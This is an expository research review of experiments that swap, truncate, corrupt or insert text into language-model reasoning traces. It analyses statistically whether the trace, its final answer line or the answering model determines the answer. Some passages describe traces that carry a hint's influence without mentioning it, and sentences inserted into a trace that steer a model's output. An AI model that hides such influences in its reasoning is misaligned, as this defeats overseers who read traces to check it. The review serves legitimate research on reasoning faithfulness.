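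Medical researchers also can't observe a smoker with the blood pressure that the same person would have had as a non-smoker. *A First Course in Causal Inference* says that a strict follower of the philosopher Karl Popper would therefore regard mediation analysis as metaphysics. But experimenters who work with language models can insert the other model's trace and measure the mismatched cells.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, were early to apply mediation analysis to traces. They had GPT-4 alter each question and obtained reasoning for both versions. For example, a question about whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan was changed to ask about Neptune. Their direct effect was the loss of accuracy from changing only the question, and their indirect effect was the loss from changing only the reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's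 accuracy was 93.5%, with a direct effect of 22.2 points and an indirect effect of 40.0. On grade-school mathematics, the direct effect was 30.0 points and the indirect effect 21.0, because GPT-4 tended to reject the altered reasoning and continue with correct steps.

Paul and colleagues take a high indirect effect to mean that the model emphasises the reasoning over the question. But neither formula uses the fourth cell, the altered question with its own reasoning. Because that question and reasoning match, GPT-4 may have been about as accurate there as on the original. If it was, and if each answer was scored against the question asked, the total effect was about zero and the interaction was about 40.0 + 22.2 = 62.2 points. Both effects would then measure the accuracy lost when the question and reasoning don't match.

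Zaman and Srivastava (2025) also measure both effects from one reference in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They added hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and studied traces that don't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the direct effect was larger for Gemma-3-4b-it on two of three datasets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two. Every indirect effect in the main experiments with this hint differed significantly from zero, which is good evidence that a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The comparison of sizes is weaker evidence, because it could change if the hinted condition were the reference. The ordinary hinted run supplies the missing cell, so checking for an interaction would take no new kind of experiment.

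Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, measured one mismatched cell in more detail. They took 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had adopted a wrong answer from a misleading cue without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace at many points, appended the part before each cut to the same question without the cue, and sampled 30 answers. When the cue was fabricated evidence, the wrong answer typically reached 50% probability about 35% of the way through the trace. When the cue only asserted the answer, this happened 72% of the way through.

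These results show that the trace can carry the cue's influence by itself. They don't show the cue's influence when it is in the question but the trace is clean, so the rest of the effect can't be divided between a direct effect and an interaction. Linzmayer and Elhadad also note that models may commit to any answer late in a trace, which could explain some of the later rise for assertions.

### Averages and additive fits

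Simple effects with opposite signs partly or wholly cancel in a main effect, as in the invented judge's table. How far they cancel depends on which answering models the experimenter includes. Suppose A's trace raises the rate of the behaviour by 30 points when A answers and lowers it by 20 when B answers, for a main effect of +5 points. With two models that respond like A and one like B, the average effect is +13 points. With one like A and three like B, it is −7.5. Someone who reports only the average could therefore conclude either that A's traces encourage the behaviour or that they discourage it.

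Fitting an additive model creates a different problem because the model has no pair terms. Each fitted value is just the row average plus the column average minus the overall average. The fitted values for the investment table are below, with the actual rates in brackets.

| | Model A answers | Model B answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace from A** | 65 (85) | 25 (5) |
| **Trace from B** | 25 (5) | −15 (5) |

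Every fitted value is off by 20 points (I/4), and one is a negative rate, which is impossible. The model still accounts for two thirds of the variance between the cells, which could look like a reasonable fit.

A logistic regression without a product term can't predict a negative rate, which makes the problem harder to notice. Its fitted values, about 80%, 10%, 10% and 0.3%, look much closer to the data. A's trace has no effect when B answers, but the regression's estimate is that A's trace multiplies the odds of the behaviour by about 38 whichever model answers.

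Fitting an additive model to only three cells is even worse, because the model fits any three perfectly, so the experimenter will see no errors even if the channels interact.

### Shapley values and shares of variance

Shapley values come from game theory and are a popular way to divide credit among several causes. They give each cause its average contribution over all the orders in which the causes could be added. With two channels there are two orders. If A's trace comes first, it contributes Y10 − Y00, and if A is already the answering model, it contributes Y11 − Y01. The average is

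Shapley value of the trace = (Y10 − Y00) + I/2

and the Shapley value of the answering model is likewise (Y01 − Y00) + I/2. The two values always sum to the full change, and in a 2×2 table they are the same as the main effects. They also treat both reference levels equally, so reversing the comparison changes only their signs. Kawakami and Tian list symmetrised direct and indirect effects that have this property too.

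Shapley values give each channel half the interaction, so readers can't tell from these values alone whether there was one. The three invented tables below, in percent, have the same Shapley values.

| | B in both roles | Only the trace from A | Only the answer from A | A in both roles | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both channels needed** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 80 | 40 and 40 |
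| **Effects add up** | 5 | 45 | 45 | 85 | 0 | 40 and 40 |
| **Either channel enough** | 5 | 85 | 85 | 85 | −80 | 40 and 40 |

A developer can stop the behaviour by replacing either channel if both are needed to produce it, but replacing only one achieves nothing if either alone is enough. The two channels can each have a Shapley value of 40 in both cases, so the interaction should always be reported alongside these values.

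Some researchers report what share of the variance each channel explains. In a 2×2 table with equally weighted cells, the variance between cells is

T²/4 + M²/4 + I²/16

where T is the main effect of the trace and M is the main effect of the answering model. In the investment table T and M are 40 and I is 80, so each term is 400 and each share is one third. A reader could easily take this to mean that the interaction is a minor part of the story, even though swapping either channel alone into B's run changes nothing.

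Shares of variance can mislead even without an interaction, because they depend on how different the chosen sources are. Suppose the answering models differ by 10 points. If an experiment compares careful traces with badly corrupted ones, the trace's effect might be 40 points, and its share would be 1600/1700, or 94%. If it compares traces from two equally careful models, the effect might be 5 points and the share 25/125, or 20%. The answering models may use traces in the same way in both experiments. When Chen, Hu and colleagues exchanged traces among seven models, the trace's share of the variance in accuracy was 99%, and that figure also depends on which models they chose.

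### When the way of asking changes the result

A two-way table can also leave out a third factor that changes both effects. Li and colleagues crossed original and edited passages with the traces written from each, and found that varying how they asked for the answer greatly changed both effects.

The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions require facts from several passages. One language model proposed replacement answers of the same type as the originals, such as another city for a city. The same model then had to recover the right answer from each version of the passage, which left 683 pairs of passages from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue. For each model under test, Li and colleagues kept only the pairs in which each trace stated the answer from its own passage and not the other answer.

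Three models answered in two ways, using the same traces and passages. In "continuation", the passage comes first, followed by the trace in the model's own thinking block, and the model then answers immediately. In a "separate answer call", a new request gives the model the question, the trace and then the passage, with thinking turned off. Each entry below lists the continuation figure first and the separate-call figure second. Accuracy is for matched pairs, in which the trace and passage agree, and the last column covers mismatched pairs.

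| Model and dataset | Pairs | Accuracy (%) | Points lost without the trace | Answers that follow the passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 533 | 96.7 / 96.2 | 4.7 / 4.7 | 24.0 / 78.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 459 | 93.4 / 93.4 | 5.2 / 8.3 | 13.6 / 74.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 638 | 87.1 / 93.7 | 6.6 / 3.7 | 14.1 / 60.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 293 | 96.4 / 94.5 | 13.7 / 11.1 | 11.8 / 62.1 |
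| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 310 | 87.7 / 87.7 | 14.4 / 19.0 | 9.5 / 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 364 | 90.2 / 93.7 | 14.1 / 9.6 | 10.7 / 40.7 |

Deleting the trace lowers accuracy by similar amounts under both ways of asking, within 4.7 points of each other. But when the trace and passage conflict, models follow the passage 29.9 to 60.6 points more often in the separate call. Someone who only deleted traces would conclude that models use traces about equally under both ways of asking.

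The deletion test never puts the trace and the passage in conflict, so it can't show which one the model would follow. High accuracy without the trace also limits the differences the test can detect. With the passage alone, gpt-oss-20b already answers 92% of the HotpotQA questions correctly under continuation, so a trace can add at most 8 points. When Li and colleagues mixed in irrelevant passages, the trace added 11 to 46 points. That gain still differed by about 7 points at most between the two ways of asking, while the rate of following the passage differed by 15 to 59 points, so this limit isn't the main explanation for the deletion test's small differences.

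### Do the trace and the passage add up?

The published cells also let readers test whether the trace and the passage have additive effects. The table below shows how often gpt-oss-20b gives a particular answer on HotpotQA, averaged over the original and edited answers.

| Support for the answer | Continuation (%) | Separate call (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and passage | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Trace only | 69.4 | 15.9 |
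| Passage only | 24.0 | 78.0 |
| Neither | 0 to 3.3 | 0 to 3.8 |

The last row is a range because Li and colleagues don't report how often a model gives the other answer when the trace and passage agree. That frequency can't exceed the error rate. The interaction is the first row plus the last row minus the middle two. It is 3 to 7 points for continuation and 2 to 6 for the separate call. Over all three models and both datasets, the interaction is between −1 and 15 points. On this evidence, the effects of the two sources look nearly additive within each way of asking.

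But the averaging almost guarantees this result. Nearly every response gives one of the two answers, so the first and last rows add up to nearly 100, as do the middle two. The interaction is the difference between these sums.

Counting only the edited answer gives a fairer test. Under continuation, gpt-oss-20b gives the edited answer 61.7% of the time when only the trace supports it and 16.3% when only the passage does. These rates sum to 78 points, while the rates when both or neither support it must sum to between 93 and 107, so the interaction is 15 to 29 points. For the separate call, it is 11 to 27 points. For the original answer under continuation, the interaction is negative, between −2 and −15 points, and averaging the two answers nearly cancels the interactions. Before allowing for sampling error, the interaction for the edited answer must be positive in eight of the twelve combinations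 of model, dataset and way of asking, and could be zero in the other four.

The original answer probably has an advantage, since the model may already know it or the edited passage may still hint at it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model tested only with separate calls, followed the passage in 77.9% of conflicts when the trace stated the edited answer, but only 38.9% when the trace stated the original one.

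The two sources might still be additive in log-odds. If gpt-oss-20b gave the edited answer 1% of the time under continuation when neither source supported it, additivity would predict 96.9% when both did, close to the observed accuracy of 96.7% for matched pairs. But the 1% is a guess, and the prediction is sensitive to it.

A much larger interaction may involve how the question is asked. In the averaged table, switching the trace changes the rate by about 70 points under continuation and 16 under the separate call. Switching the passage changes it by about 25 points under continuation and 78 under the separate call. An experimenter who used only continuation would conclude that the trace mostly determines the answer, while one who used only separate calls would credit the passage.

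The two ways of asking differ in where the trace sits, what comes last and what the instructions say, so it isn't obvious which difference causes the gap. Li and colleagues tested the effect of order by moving the passage before the trace in the separate call. For Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, this change alone closed 60 to 91% of the gap. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, it closed only 7 of the 54 points, so most of that model's gap comes from the trace's placement and the instructions, which changed together. Labelling the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning didn't make the models follow it more.

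Li and colleagues found that instructing Qwen3-14B to check the trace against the passage didn't help either. The model followed the passage in 12.9% of HotpotQA conflicts with the instruction and 14.1% without it. When they let it reason afresh and presented the old trace as notes that might be wrong, it followed the passage in 86.6%.

All of these conflicts involve traces that state an answer outright, because Li and colleagues discarded the others. This selection may matter a good deal, because in a separate test on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-4B answered 48.0% correctly with its full trace, 46.0% with only the trace's last line and 42.1% with everything except that line.

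## The view that the trace decides

If the trace decides the answer, models that answer the same question from the same trace should all give the same answer, whatever each would have answered on its own. In a table of trace sources and answering models, changing the trace would have a large effect on the answer for every answering model, changing the answering model would have almost none, and the interaction would be close to zero.

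Some results seem to fit this view closely. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, had five models exchange traces on 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which asks for a clinical value calculated from a patient's notes. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 10% correctly with an empty trace and 41% with traces from QwQ-32B, a model about twenty times larger. QwQ-32B also scored 41% with those traces. Bad traces can also lower accuracy, as when gpt-oss-20b fell from 45% with an empty trace to 21% with the smallest model's traces.

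### Seven models exchange traces

The best evidence for this view comes from the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had seven reasoning models answer questions using their own traces and one another's. The questions came from ChaosNLI, a collection of examples that people tend to disagree on, each with votes from 100 people. In two of its three sets, MNLI (1,599 questions) and SNLI (1,514), the model decides whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given some context. In the third, αNLI (1,532), it picks the more likely of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end.

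For each question, the experimenters put a trace in the answering model's thinking section, closed the section, and added "Based on the reasoning so far, the Answer is:". They then read the scores the model gave to the option letters. To measure accuracy, they counted the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. Chen and colleagues also turned the scores into probabilities and compared them with the human votes, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the options.

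Each measure fills a table of 49 cells, to which they fitted an additive model. They squared the terms for the answering models, the terms for the trace sources and the residuals, added up each kind of square over all the cells, and divided by the total sum of squares:

share of the trace = SS(trace) / [SS(trace) + SS(answering model) + SS(residual)]

The residual normally contains random error as well as any interaction. For these questions and traces, it contains only the interaction, because an answering model's scores for a given question and trace are the same every time. The shares with complete traces, in percent, are as follows.

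| Questions | Measure | Trace | Answering model | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Accuracy | 99.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| MNLI | Distance from human votes | 8.7 | 83.3 | 8.1 |
| MNLI | Rank correlation | 13.1 | 71.1 | 15.7 |
| SNLI | Accuracy | 98.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| SNLI | Distance from human votes | 22.2 | 67.7 | 10.1 |
| SNLI | Rank correlation | 3.3 | 81.7 | 15.0 |
| αNLI | Accuracy | 99.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
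| αNLI | Distance from human votes | 15.2 | 76.9 | 7.9 |
| αNLI | Rank correlation | 99.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

(With only two options, as in αNLI, ranking them correctly is the same thing as choosing the right one.)

Even a 99% share can amount to a small difference in accuracy. When the models answered from their own traces, their accuracies ranged from 60.9% to 68.9% on MNLI, but only from 75.0% to 77.8% on SNLI and from 86.0% to 89.0% on αNLI. So on SNLI and αNLI, the differences attributed almost entirely to the trace are only about three points.

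However, the interaction is also tiny in absolute terms. Since the answering model hardly matters, these matched accuracies must be close to each trace source's average, so they can be used to convert the shares back into points. A typical pair term is then between 0.1 and 0.2 points, or one to three questions per set. Without a trace, the seven models' accuracies on MNLI range from 43.7% to 73.4%, and a shared trace removes almost all of that 30-point spread. For the model's top choice, given a complete trace, the effects of the trace source and the answering model are very nearly additive.

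### What the answering model keeps

The other rows of the table limit this view. Chen and colleagues conclude that the trace determines the top option, while the answering model determines how the remaining probability is spread. Their figure of over 80% for the answering model's share is slightly high, since the share ranges from 67.7% to 83.3% when αNLI's rank correlation is left out.

Their way of computing probabilities may inflate some of these figures. They divide each option's score by the sum of the scores, so scores of 20, 16 and 14 become 40%, 32% and 28%. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the model's behavior, but it would change the probabilities to 37.5%, 32.5% and 30%. If one model's scores are uniformly higher than another's, the two models will therefore appear to differ in how their uncertainty is spread across the options.

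Chen and colleagues checked this on MNLI with a softmax, the usual conversion, which is unaffected by such constants. The answering model's share of the distance fell only from 83.3% to 77.1%. But they used a temperature of 10, which flattens the probabilities (to 45%, 30% and 25% in the example). At a temperature of 1, the top option in the example would get 98%, and the distance from the human votes would depend mainly on which option ranks first. The trace would then probably have a larger share.

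The rank correlation is the better evidence because it doesn't depend on the conversion. On MNLI and SNLI, models given the same trace mostly agree on the best option but still differ in how they order the others. So anyone who uses a model's probabilities, for example to decide when a person should review an answer, can't assume that the trace determines them.

### Partial traces

Chen and colleagues also cut each trace into ten parts and asked for an answer after each part. Before the first part, the answering model accounts for 100% of the variance in accuracy because there is no trace yet. The trace's share then grows, but so does the residual's. The entries below list the shares of the trace, the answering model and the residual, in that order.

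| Amount of trace shown | MNLI (%) | SNLI (%) | αNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 / 85.2 / 10.6 | 32.4 / 57.4 / 10.2 | 41.7 / 45.2 / 13.1 |
| 80% | 38.3 / 44.1 / 17.5 | 33.2 / 43.0 / 23.8 | 76.2 / 9.6 / 14.2 |
| 90% | 65.2 / 22.4 / 12.4 | 43.9 / 34.8 / 21.2 | 83.5 / 5.3 / 11.2 |
| 100% | 99.5 / 0.1 / 0.4 | 98.6 / 0.2 / 1.2 | 99.4 / 0.1 / 0.5 |

When models are given 80% of the trace on SNLI, the interaction accounts for 23.8% of the variance, not far below the trace's own 33.2%. This is likely because models adopt the trace's conclusion at different points. Partway through, some already give that conclusion while others still answer as they would have without the trace, so the effect of changing the trace depends on the model.

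Chen and colleagues anticipate this worry and argue that the residuals are consistently small, often under 10%, and so can't overturn their conclusions. This is convincing for complete traces but less so for accuracy with partial traces, where 18 of the 27 residuals are above 10%.

The last tenth of the trace matters more than anything before it. On SNLI, it raises the trace's share from 43.9% to 98.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to traces usually ending with an explicit choice of option, but they didn't test this explanation by changing the endings.

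### The same score is not the same answer

Everything so far concerns accuracy, which is an average over questions, so two models that each score 76% can get different questions right. Each is wrong on 24% of the questions. If their mistakes never coincided, one would be right and the other wrong on 48% of the questions, and their cells in the table would still be equal.

I doubt that much of this is going on in Chen and colleagues' complete traces, because the totals are too close. If two models differ on D questions, and each difference is equally likely to favour either one, their totals will typically differ by about √D. Going by the shares and the matched accuracies, two models with the same trace typically differ by two to five correct answers per set. That suggests that one is right where the other is wrong on perhaps a few dozen questions at most, out of about 1,500. (On MNLI and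 SNLI, they could also both be wrong in different ways.)

Other data fit the view less neatly. Pal and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer. On MedCalc-Bench, this agreement rose from 25% to as much as 66% when the models shared a trace. Some of it was agreement on the same wrong answer, which is useful evidence for the view, since two models can agree on a right answer simply because both know it. But even at 66% agreement, two models gave different answers to about a third of the questions. Average scores don't show these differences. Four of the five models scored between 37% and 39% with QwQ-32B's traces in the version used for the main results, which had answer statements removed.

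Agreement between models can also change while accuracy stays about the same. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small DeepSeek model further on MedCalc-Bench, and gave five other models its traces from before and after this training. Agreement among the five rose from 11% to 39%, so the new traces had much more influence over the answers, but average accuracy went from 30% to 29%.

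Their accuracy table also lets readers repeat Chen and colleagues' calculation on different models and questions, with and without the sentences that state an answer.

| Traces on MedCalc-Bench | Trace (%) | Answering model (%) | Residual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| Answer statements removed | 66 | 20 | 14 |

Most of the change comes from the smallest model. With complete traces from the three strongest models, it scored 38% to 41%, about as well as the other models. Without the answer statements, it scored 26% to 34%, while the other four models' scores with those traces changed by six points at most. The smallest model could apparently repeat a result that it couldn't always work out from the steps. The residuals are weaker evidence, because with only 100 questions per cell they could easily be due to chance.

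Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, measured how often a model reaches the same conclusion as the trace it reads, whether that conclusion is right or wrong. They crossed four trace sources with seven answering models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the models reached the trace's conclusion 96.6% of the time, and every answering model's average was between 96% and 98%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, the figure was 80.5%. Mistral-7B accounted for most of the drop. It followed the trace on 97% of GSM8K problems but only 33% of CommonsenseQA questions, while every other model stayed at or above 77%.

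These rates are high partly because the traces ended with the answer and the prompt told the answering model to use "the logic provided". They also conflict with a second measurement, which used the 833 GSM8K problems that all four trace sources solved. Falcon3-10B failed 688 of these on its own, and a correct trace repaired only 49% of those failures. That leaves about 350 problems on which it didn't reach the trace's conclusion, over a quarter of the full set of 1,319, yet its reported agreement on the full set is 97%. The two figures can't both be right for the same traces and prompt. Perhaps the traces included their last line in only one of the measurements. Until that is cleared up, I wouldn't put much weight on the finding that the benefit of a good trace depends mostly on the answering model.

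Aggarwal and colleagues also told each trace source to rewrite its own traces with a fatal error and without the final answer. On GSM8K, these traces overturned 49.2% of the answers that models had got right on their own, so a trace can mislead without stating a conclusion. The trace source seemed to matter most in this test. Traces from Phi4-Reasoning overturned 77% of correct answers, while those from DeepSeek-R1 overturned only 15%. But DeepSeek-R1 often declined to add an error and returned a correct trace, so much of that gap comes from how often the traces actually contained an error.

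### When the answering model's own ability enters

If a weak model copies an answer from a strong model's trace, the trace has decided the answer, but only in a limited sense. Cheng and colleagues investigated how often this happens. They used questions from AIME, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with up to ten options) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles whose solution is a grid of facts). The weaker models read increasing portions of the stronger models' traces, a tenth more each time, and either had to answer at once (forced answers) or could reason further first (continued reasoning). Each result is the majority answer from five samples.

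Models that answered from another model's complete trace scored nearly as well as the model that wrote it. On AIME, the answering models solved between 16% and 46% of the problems with their own traces, while the trace writers solved between 70% and 84%. With the trace writers' traces, the answering models came within 0.17 points of the trace writers on average. The gap was 0.46 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, where some answers failed because they were in the wrong format.

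Cheng and colleagues then took the cases in which the trace writer was right and the answering model was right at some point. They checked whether the answering model's first correct answer came before or after the trace had stated the solution. The table shows the share of these cases in which it came before.

| | Forced answers (%) | Continued reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5 | 88.1 |
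| MMLU-Pro | 64.4 | not reported |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1 | 77.1 |

When models were forced to answer on AIME, 94.5% of first correct answers came only after the solution had appeared in the trace. With Qwen3-4B's traces, the accuracies of the four answering models also rose almost together. These results fit the view that the trace decides the answer, but the models seem much more to be reading off an answer than following an argument.

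The AIME figures come from a simple search for the correct whole number anywhere in the trace. The search also counts any intermediate result that happens to equal the answer, so it will sometimes place the trace's statement of the answer too early. The true share of forced answers that came before that statement may therefore be higher than 5.5%.

On MMLU-Pro, the answering models performed differently before they had read any of the trace, and they kept roughly the same order until they converged near the end. A model may know or guess the answer to such a question, so a correct answer depends more on the model's own ability and less on the trace. On ZebraLogic, the answering models started out equally poor and diverged only when the later parts of the trace became informative. Some models got more out of the same text than others, which is an interaction between the trace and the answering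 model. When forced to answer, a model typically needed to see about 83% of the solution's individual facts before it first got the whole puzzle right.

Results differ when the answering model can continue the reasoning. On ZebraLogic, models first succeeded with only about 38% of the facts stated. On AIME, most first successes came before the solution appeared in the trace, though this count probably includes problems that the answering model could solve without any trace. Cheng and colleagues separately examined 494 AIME cases in which the model could not solve the problem without a trace and the solution had not yet appeared. About half of these partial traces mainly set up an approach, and about half contained worked steps towards the answer. Partial traces therefore help even when they contain no solution to copy. But the answering model writes the rest of the reasoning itself, so it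 makes little sense to credit the result to the trace source alone.

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, ran the opposite test, with partial traces that had led the model that wrote them to a wrong answer. They gave these traces to another model, usually a stronger one, and counted how often it gave the same wrong answer and how often it answered correctly. The ranges below cover the model pairs on MMLU-Pro.

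| Amount of trace | Way of answering | Same wrong answer (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Forced | 28–42 | 14–30 |
| 20% | Continued reasoning | 14–24 | 46–69 |
| 80% | Forced | 57–75 | 9–24 |
| 80% | Continued reasoning | 40–60 | 21–45 |

Models given most of a bad trace and no chance to reconsider usually repeated its mistake. When they could continue reasoning, they recovered more often, and the strongest models recovered most often. The trace doesn't cause all of the repetition, since two models may choose the same wrong option without one. The rise in repetition from 20% to 80% of the trace isn't due only to the longer trace either, because the questions that the first model still had wrong at 80% are probably harder. A fairer estimate would subtract how often the second model gives the same wrong answer without a trace.

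Ballon and colleagues have good evidence that the content of a trace matters, not just its length or style. Complete traces raised their writers' accuracy by 18 to 33 points over no trace. Traces of the same length from a different question changed accuracy by −18 to +3 points, and the right trace with its words shuffled added at most 11 points.

### Sentences inserted into a trace

Inserting a single sentence into a trace can change the answer, even when the model writes the rest of the trace. Hao and colleagues used 50 requests for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that models almost always include, such as Einstein. At the start of the model's thinking, they inserted an instruction to leave that item out, with either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientists have misused Einstein's name). The model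 then finished the trace and answered. The table shows the percentage of lists that still included the item, based on 100 answers per question in each condition.

| Answering model | Nothing inserted | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

The smallest drop is 56 points, so text in the trace has a causal effect on the answer. But the inserted sentence is closer to an instruction than an argument, because it specifies what the answer must leave out. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the instruction.

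The answering model also matters. Giving the plausible reason instead of the extreme one raises the rate by 17 points in DeepSeek-R1 and lowers it by 1 point in Qwen3-235B, an interaction of 18 points. The spread between questions implies a standard error of about 7 points, or less if the same questions tend to be resistant in every condition, so the interaction is unlikely to be chance. DeepSeek-R1's rates also varied much more across the 50 questions, with a standard deviation of over 30 points under either reason, compared with about 8 for Qwen3-235B.

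## The view that the stated answer decides

In the experiment where seven models exchanged traces, the last tenth of a trace mattered more than everything before it, perhaps because traces tend to end by naming an option. On AIME, too, most forced answers became correct only after the solution had appeared in the supplied trace. These results suggest a narrower version of the view that the trace decides, in which the answer written at the end of the trace may determine the model's final answer, rather than the reasoning before it. If so, changing the written answer should change the final answer regardless of the reasoning above it, and changing only the reasoning should have little effect.

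### Crossing the reasoning with the answer line

Garcia tested this by combining correct and corrupted reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. Garcia gave the combinations to Qwen 2.5-3B, with 300 questions per cell, and Qwen3-8B, with 150. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| | Qwen 2.5-3B, correct line | Qwen 2.5-3B, wrong line | Qwen3-8B, correct line | Qwen3-8B, wrong line |
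|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct reasoning** | 100 | 40 | 100.0 | 35.3 |
| **Corrupted reasoning** | 95 | 2 | 98.7 | 4.7 |

Both models needed the trace, since Qwen 2.5-3B solved only 6% of such questions and Qwen3-8B at most 1% when they had to answer immediately without one. They were nearly always right when the trace's answer line was correct, even if the reasoning above it was wrong. When the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong, they repeated the wrong answer in 56% and 65% of cases, respectively.

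Garcia had predicted that accuracy would be high only in the two cells with correct reasoning if the reasoning decides, and only in the two cells with a correct stated answer if the stated answer decides. The results are much closer to the second pattern. But if the stated answer decided everything, accuracy would be the same in the two cells where it is wrong. In the smaller model, accuracy in those cells is 2% with wrong reasoning and 40% with correct reasoning.

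Garcia's summary of the table understates this. It puts the effect of the reasoning at 1 to 5 points, but that range covers only reasoning beside a correct line, where the effect is smallest. It puts the effect of the line at 56 to 94 points, which includes the line below corrupted reasoning, where the effect is largest. The 56 is actually the rate of repeating the wrong line, and the smallest gap in accuracy is 60 points. The following figures, in percentage points, are calculated from the published cells.

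| | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of reasoning, correct line | 5 | 1.3 |
| Effect of reasoning, wrong line | 38 | 30.6 |
| Main effect of reasoning | 21.5 | 16.0 |
| Effect of line, correct reasoning | 60 | 64.7 |
| Effect of line, corrupted reasoning | 93 | 94.0 |
| Main effect of line | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Interaction | −33 | −29.3 |

The answer line matters more than the reasoning on every comparison, so Garcia's main conclusion stands, but the size of the lead depends on the comparison used. For Qwen3-8B, Garcia compares 94 points for the answer line with 1 for the reasoning, a ratio of about 70. The ratio of the main effects is about 5.

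The interactions are too large to be chance. If the cells are treated as independent, the standard errors of the interactions are about 3 points for Qwen 2.5-3B and 4 for Qwen3-8B. However, a negative interaction was unavoidable because no cell can exceed 100%. If the effects were additive, the top left cell for Qwen 2.5-3B would be 95 + 40 − 2 = 133%. Given the other three cells, the interaction had to be −33 points or lower.

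Log-odds have no such limit, but we can't tell from these data whether the reasoning and the line interact on that scale. A cell with no errors has infinite odds, and the usual remedy is to add half a count to both the right and the wrong answers in every cell. The interaction is then about 0.1 for Qwen 2.5-3B, with a standard error near 1.5, and about −0.7 for Qwen3-8B, with a standard error of 1.6. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the cell at the ceiling. One error among its 300 answers instead of none would have moved the first estimate from 0.1 to −1.0. A 95% interval for the smaller model runs from about −2.9 to 3.0, so the effect of reasoning on the odds could differ almost twentyfold between the two lines, in either direction.

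Assuming independent action, in which either part can produce the right answer by itself, fits better than adding their effects in percentage points. It predicts 97% for the top left cell in Qwen 2.5-3B and 99% in Qwen3-8B, against 100% observed in both. So most of the −33 points may reflect overlap, because a correct answer line is almost always enough and leaves correct reasoning very little to add.

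### Removing and moving the line

The 40% accuracy with correct reasoning and a wrong answer line doesn't measure the effect of the reasoning alone, because the wrong line pushes the model toward a wrong answer. Garcia also tested the model with the answer line removed.

When the trace included the line that states the answer, corrupting the last third of the trace lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. Garcia then replaced that line with a sentence that states no answer, and corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. Researchers often corrupt parts of a trace to find out which steps a model relies on. Here they would have concluded that the final steps are crucial, although nearly all of the effect came from a sentence that does no calculation.

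The last third of a short solution may contain little besides the answer line, so this test is better evidence about the line than about the late calculations. The replacement sentence can also cause errors itself. "Let me verify this computation" led Qwen 2.5-7B to put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers. With a more neutral sentence, the same model's accuracy still fell from 61% to 27% before any corruption. Garcia therefore looked separately at the 76 out of 300 questions that the model got right both with and without the line. Although the model could finish these questions from the steps alone, corrupting the last third spoiled 74 of the answers when the line was there, compared with 8 when it wasn't.

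Estimates of a model's accuracy from the steps alone vary a good deal. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 96% in the test above, 58% on another set of 200 questions, and 61% to 75% in a further test with three other replacement sentences. On the set where it scored 58% without a stated answer, it repeated a wrong stated answer 87% of the time. So it often gave the wrong answer even when it could have reached the right one from the steps. As in the HotpotQA experiment, deleting a source and contradicting it measure different things.

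The position of the stated answer matters as much as its content. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the trace, but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a header before the question. In another test, a wrong last line misled the model in 32 of 100 cases, while a closing sentence that stated no answer never led to the wrong answer. The effect is itself an interaction, since it needs both an explicit answer and a place at the end.

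### Wrong lines and model size

Garcia gave eleven models correct reasoning with a wrong last line, using an ordinary ending and a stronger one. The table shows how often, in percent, each instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow users' instructions) followed the wrong answer.

| Answering model | Ordinary ending | Stronger ending |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | – | 63 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | – | 47 |
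| Qwen 2.5-7B | 59 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98 | – |
| Mistral-7B | – | 98 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 73 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 6 | 18 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1 | – |

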